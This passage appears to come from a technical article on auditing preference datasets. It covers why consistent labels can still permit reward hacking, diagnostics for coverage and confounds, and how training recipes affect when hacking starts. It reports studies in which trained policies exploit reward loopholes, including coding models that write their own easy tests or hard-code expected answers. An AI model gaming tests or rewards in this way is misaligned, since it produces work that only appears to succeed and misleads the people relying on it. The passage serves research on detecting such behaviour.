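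This method can't replace a forecast, because the behavior vector requires responses from the trained model. A high-ranking pair also doesn't show what the dataset teaches overall. The lowest-ranked pairs teach the opposite lesson, since the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies. Someone who looked only at the dataset would find examples of both lessons and still have to work out which the model would mostly learn.

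Tracing can still help with the next dataset. Before training the same model again, an auditor can compare the new pairs with the saved behavior vector and look more closely at them if their average similarity is higher than before. The OLMo 2 experiments don't test this use. A different model would need a new vector, because two models' activations aren't directly comparable.

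## Why a consistent dataset can still lead to reward hacking

Even if a preference dataset's annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier choices, its labels contain no cycles, and comparison with other models reveals no label errors, a policy trained on it may still hack the reward. This is because the pairs may lack the comparisons that would have ruled out a bad rule.

### What the labels leave open

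The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Labels constrain the reward only on the responses that annotators compared and, less firmly, on similar ones.
2. Many reward functions fit the labels equally well, and some of them give high scores to bad responses that nobody compared.
3. Optimization moves the policy toward high-scoring responses, which may be very different from the ones that annotators compared.
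4. Therefore, no audit of the labels alone can rule out reward hacking.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for DPO. Suppose one policy gives the chosen response a probability of 2% and the rejected one 1%. A second policy gives them 0.2% and 0.1%, and puts the other 99.7% on nonsense. The ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is 2 to 1 in both cases, so the two policies have the same DPO loss.

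A neural network is unlikely to settle on the second policy, because it generalizes from each response to similar ones. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while the probabilities of other responses barely changed. The argument therefore shows that the outcome depends on how the model generalizes, not that hacking is likely. The labels contain no information about how the model will generalize.

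Reward models can generalize differently even from the same labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on test pairs resembling their training data but diverged on other data. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different best responses from the same set of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, so an auditor who always retrains from the same base model will underestimate how differently reward models can generalize from the same labels.

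### When the correct answer is always longer

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with a long, correct response and a short, incorrect one. Careful annotators always choose the correct response, so they agree perfectly and no label is wrong.

Now consider a reward that gives $a$ points for being correct and $b$ points for being long. In every pair, the chosen response leads by $a + b$ points, so any two rewards with the same sum fit the labels equally well:

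| Points for correct | Points for long | Lead of the chosen response | Long wrong answer compared with short correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 points lower |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | equal |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 points higher |
| −1 | 5 | 4 | 6 points higher |

All four rewards have a loss of 0.018 per pair and would predict every held-out label correctly, although the last one penalizes correct answers. Adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them. An auditor who checked for length bias would notice that the long response always wins, but couldn't tell whether the annotators cared about length.

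Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found similar failures with simulated robots. They took labels for 52,326 pairs of robot movements from a known true reward, trained a reward model on them, and trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
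|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Moving it further in that direction was therefore nearly always an improvement, and the reward model learned to reward this movement even after the spoon had passed the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. The learned reward scored this policy at 277 and the successful policy at 124, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than the robot's policy training.

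These reward models were small networks without the background knowledge of a language model, and a language model may be less likely to make such crude mistakes. But the experiment shows that high accuracy on clean labels is not enough. With errors added to the labels, the learned rewards looked closer to the true reward on the training examples, but further from it in the situations that the trained robots reached.

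### Counting the pairs that separate two traits

In the length example, the correct response is never the shorter one, which is an obvious warning sign. In the earlier example of the hurried annotators, the shorter response was the accurate one in 30 of 100 pairs, so careful labels on those pairs would have contradicted the rule that longer is better.

Let $s$ be the share of pairs in which two traits favor opposite responses. If every pair has exactly one response with each trait and the preferences are weak, estimating the effect of each trait takes about

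$$\frac{1}{4s(1-s)}$$

times as many labels as it would if the traits came apart in half of the pairs.

| Pairs that separate the traits | Labels needed, relative to 50% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 time |
| 20% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 2.8 times |
| 2% | 13 times |
| 0.5% | 50 times |
| 0% | no number is enough |

Adding 100 pairs with a short correct answer to the 1,000 in the example would raise their share from zero to 9% and reduce the multiplier to about 3. Pairs that differ in only one of the traits also help.

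The auditor can estimate $s$ by reading a random sample. If none of 200 pairs separates the traits, the true share is probably below 1.5%. The auditor should count separately for each kind of task, because a dataset may separate length from accuracy in math questions but not in medical ones.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how much this matters. They used UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction following, and generated labels from a reward that gave three times as much weight to instruction following. They then varied the correlation between the two traits in the training data and tested the reward models on new pairs:

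| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy on familiar data fell by less than two points, while accuracy on pairs with the opposite correlation lost nearly half its margin over chance. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation is 0.63. These accuracy results are good evidence that the diagnostic predicts misgeneralization in reward models, although the researchers didn't train policies. Some of the gap between the two accuracies has another cause, since it was already almost five points when the traits were uncorrelated.

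A trait of the prompt can also correlate with the criterion annotators apply. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to a different set for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave reward models the intended criterion as an input and tested them on combinations of prompt type and criterion missing from the training data, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests. Accuracy was just under 55%, and it improved when the training data included more of these combinations.

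One recommended remedy is to build pairs that vary one trait at a time. Another is to ask annotators for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) points out that a choice between two responses conveys at most one bit of information, and any feature correlated with the choice could explain it. A short reason, such as "this one gets the date right", can show which feature mattered. But annotators don't always know why they chose a response, so the auditor should treat their reasons as evidence, not fact.

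### Similarity within pairs

A simpler diagnostic measures how similar the two responses in each pair are. Shen and colleagues measured this with an embedding model and found that HH-RLHF has many more pairs with similar responses than UltraFeedback. They trained reward models only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. Training on the dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model, which had 350 million parameters, but made little difference for models with a billion or more.

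This weak result isn't surprising. Very different responses usually differ in many traits at once, so the label doesn't show which trait mattered, while similar responses may isolate a single trait but leave annotators with no real preference. An auditor should therefore use similarity to choose which pairs to read, and shouldn't set a minimum or maximum similarity.

### Distance from the policy

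Coverage also depends on whether the dataset's responses resemble the policy's. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) calls a response on-policy if its probability under the starting model exceeds a small threshold. Long responses always have tiny probabilities, so in practice an auditor should compare the average log-probability per token with that of the model's own samples. The auditor can also compare the ranges of traits such as length in the dataset and in the model's samples, particularly best-of-N samples, which show where optimization is likely to lead.

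*P$^2$-DPO* also argues that DPO learns almost nothing from a chosen response that the starting model would almost never write, because dividing by the response's near-zero probability under that model makes the implied reward infinite. This explanation can't be right at the start of training, when the policy and the starting model are identical and the implied reward is zero.

A weaker version of the argument holds. Suppose training raises the chosen response's probability from $e^{-100}$ to $e^{-60}$ while the rejected response's probability stays the same. With β = 0.1, the chosen response's implicit reward leads by 4 points and the pair has almost no further influence on training, yet the policy will still never write that response. DPO can therefore fit off-policy labels well without learning to produce the chosen responses.

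### Do on-policy pairs lead to better policies?

Several experiments compare DPO on a model's own responses (on-policy) with DPO on responses from elsewhere (off-policy), and the results are mixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) found that on-policy training performed better and improved steadily over repeated rounds, while existing methods could get worse. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy pairs raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 5.7 points in math and 7.0 in coding relative to off-policy pairs, but lowered it by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations.

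The best source of preference pairs also depends on the starting model. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had been through only supervised fine-tuning did better with pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than with its own (on-policy) pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already trained to follow instructions, did better with on-policy pairs.

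Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, offer an explanation. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from the distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, this policy imitates the chosen responses. A weak model can therefore improve a lot by training on a stronger model's answers. In experiments, improving the chosen responses consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. For a response that appears in neither group, the ratio is 0/0, so the formula doesn't determine what the policy will do.

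These studies mostly measure how good the trained policy is, and a better policy may still exploit its reward. Distance from the policy also can't be the only criterion for choosing data, because a weak model's own responses may include few good ones. Experiments with reward models provide more relevant evidence about reward hacking.

### Does reward-model accuracy predict the policy's quality?

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* tested coverage with labels that were consistent by design. The researchers used an existing reward model as the ground truth and had it label every pair. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and responses from the policy, Pythia-2.8B:

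| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | 76.2% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 58.7% | 61.6% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Reward variance | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

An auditor with only UltraFeedback pairs would prefer the first reward model, which is the least accurate on the policy's own responses. The researchers report that reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's responses worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking. Because the same ground truth labeled every pair, label errors can't explain the difference. Replacing three-quarters of the pairs produced most of the gain in accuracy on the policy's responses and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by only three points.

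The last row of the table measures how widely the reward model spreads its scores over the policy's responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

If a reward model gives all of the policy's responses nearly the same score, the scores provide little training signal, even if they rank the responses perfectly. To compare reward models by the variance of their scores, the auditor has to put them all on the same scale, since doubling every score quadruples the variance.

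On UltraFeedback, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. The negative correlation may be misleading because it comes from only six reward models, one of which the researchers deliberately made perfectly accurate but with compressed scores. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores but not in the true reward, so high variance isn't enough either. The best reward model also differed between policies, so an audit result for one policy may not apply to another.

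*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* trained ten reward models on the same pairs with different shares of labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the ground truth for the other nine. A reward model's accuracy had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. The paper calls these correlations weak, but accuracy would be a useful forecast if they held for real datasets.

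This finding may not hold, because the training sets differed only in which labels were randomly flipped, so no reward model learned from data with a length bias or a gap in coverage that the others lacked. This may also explain why measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses didn't consistently improve the forecasts. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N but rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning.

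More recent work suggests that the choice of test pairs matters. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark with new human prompts and reports that its scores correlate highly with performance in later use. Held-out pairs from the training dataset share its gaps, but a separate benchmark can include pairs on which a shortcut fails. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review, cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict policy performance better than its average, which makes sense if training pushes policies toward the reward model's weaknesses.

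An auditor can run a similar check by sampling 400 pairs from the starting model, having careful annotators label them, and testing a trial reward model on them. If the reward model is much less accurate on these pairs than on held-out pairs from the dataset, the dataset's coverage is probably poor. The margin of error would be about ±5 points, small enough to detect the 17-point gap in the first column of the table.

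### The same data under different training recipes

How the developer trains the policy also affects when hacking appears. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 reinforcement learning runs under 33 recipes, which differed in the starting model, the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of responses sampled per prompt. The models had 0.6 or 4 billion parameters and solved programming problems.

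The reward came from running the models' code, not from preference labels, and it had known loopholes. In one setting, a model could earn full reward by writing its own easy tests. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to examples in the prompt. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses exploited the loophole.

Models that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset earlier, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training recipes. Sampling more responses per prompt could make onset earlier, probably because it makes rare hacks easier to find. If 1% of responses are hacks, 16 samples have a 15% chance of including at least one, while 64 samples have a 47% chance.

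To predict the onset of hacking, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, hack or fail each problem. The simulator uses a few real runs to estimate how a reward for one answer changes the model's behavior on other problems. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median onset for eight new recipes on the larger model. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. Both averages include one recipe with zero error, apparently because hacking never became dominant. Excluding that recipe raises the simulator's average error to 12.9%.

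They also used the simulator to choose four new prompt orders. In real training, reward hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary orders of the same prompts. An audit that ignores the training recipe would give the same result for all eight.

The simulator would be hard to apply to preference data because Deng and colleagues knew the loopholes in advance and could detect hacks automatically, while the weaknesses of a learned reward are usually unknown. But the dependence on the training recipe probably carries over, since policies trained on a learned reward also have to find high-scoring responses by sampling. So an auditor who finds an exploitable trait in 1% of the starting model's responses can't tell from that figure alone how soon that trait will dominate. Short trial runs under the planned recipe would give better evidence, if people read the highest-scoring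 responses at regular intervals.
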